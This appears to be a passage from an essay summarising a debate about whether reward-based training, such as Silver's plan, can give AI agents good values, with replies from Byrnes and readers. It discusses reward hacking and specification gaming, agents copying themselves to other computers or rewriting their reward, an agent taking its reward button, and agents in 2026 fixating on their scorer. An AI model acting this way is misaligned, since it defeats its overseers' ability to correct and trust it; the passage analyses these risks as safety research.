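He argued that an agent that never stops learning can, by contrast, often correct failures of learning. A CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would get no reward and could learn from its mistake. This doesn't work when the mistake is irreversible, as when an agent copies itself to other computers or rewrites its reward, or when the agent avoids the situation that would teach it better, like the agent that has two paths and never takes the right-hand one. Further learning doesn't correct failures of the reward, because from the agent's point of view nothing has gone wrong.

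Another reader saw reason for optimism because specification gaming hurts performance so badly. An agent that writes papers which look good but are worthless won't make anyone rich, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build anything really powerful. Byrnes thinks they could get around the problem with a simple reward button. They could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, wait a year to make sure the money is real and legally earned, and only then press the button. The agent would have to be able to learn from very rare rewards, but it would not need good values. The method would work until the agent could take the button for itself.

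The same method wouldn't get an agent to solve the problem of giving AI good values. The person with the button can check a bank balance, but they would have to judge whether a proposed solution was correct, and would end up rewarding convincing arguments. The reader was more hopeful, since checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. That is true in mathematics and much of engineering, but it is less clear for the problem of giving AI good values, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound.

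A third reader said a supporter of Silver might reply that the plan is only a sketch and that researchers will have time to improve it before AI can do anything catastrophic. This is probably the strongest reply. Whether it holds depends largely on whether serious failures become apparent while people can still correct them. The agents that became preoccupied with their scorer in 2026 were caught, which supports the reply. But Cotra told Axios that merely securing test environments is a "losing battle" if more capable agents have the same motives.

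Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless either. Some people are both highly capable and kind, and he believes something in the brain's reward system makes other people's welfare matter to them. Nobody knows how it works, and he is trying to find out. One reader doubted that reward could explain this, because people get so much of their character from evolution and from copying those around them. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward. For example, an inborn fear of heights teaches people to keep away from cliffs in places their ancestors never saw. If concern for others works similarly, training on reward could produce good values, but the reward would have to respond to the agent's thoughts about other people as well as its actions.
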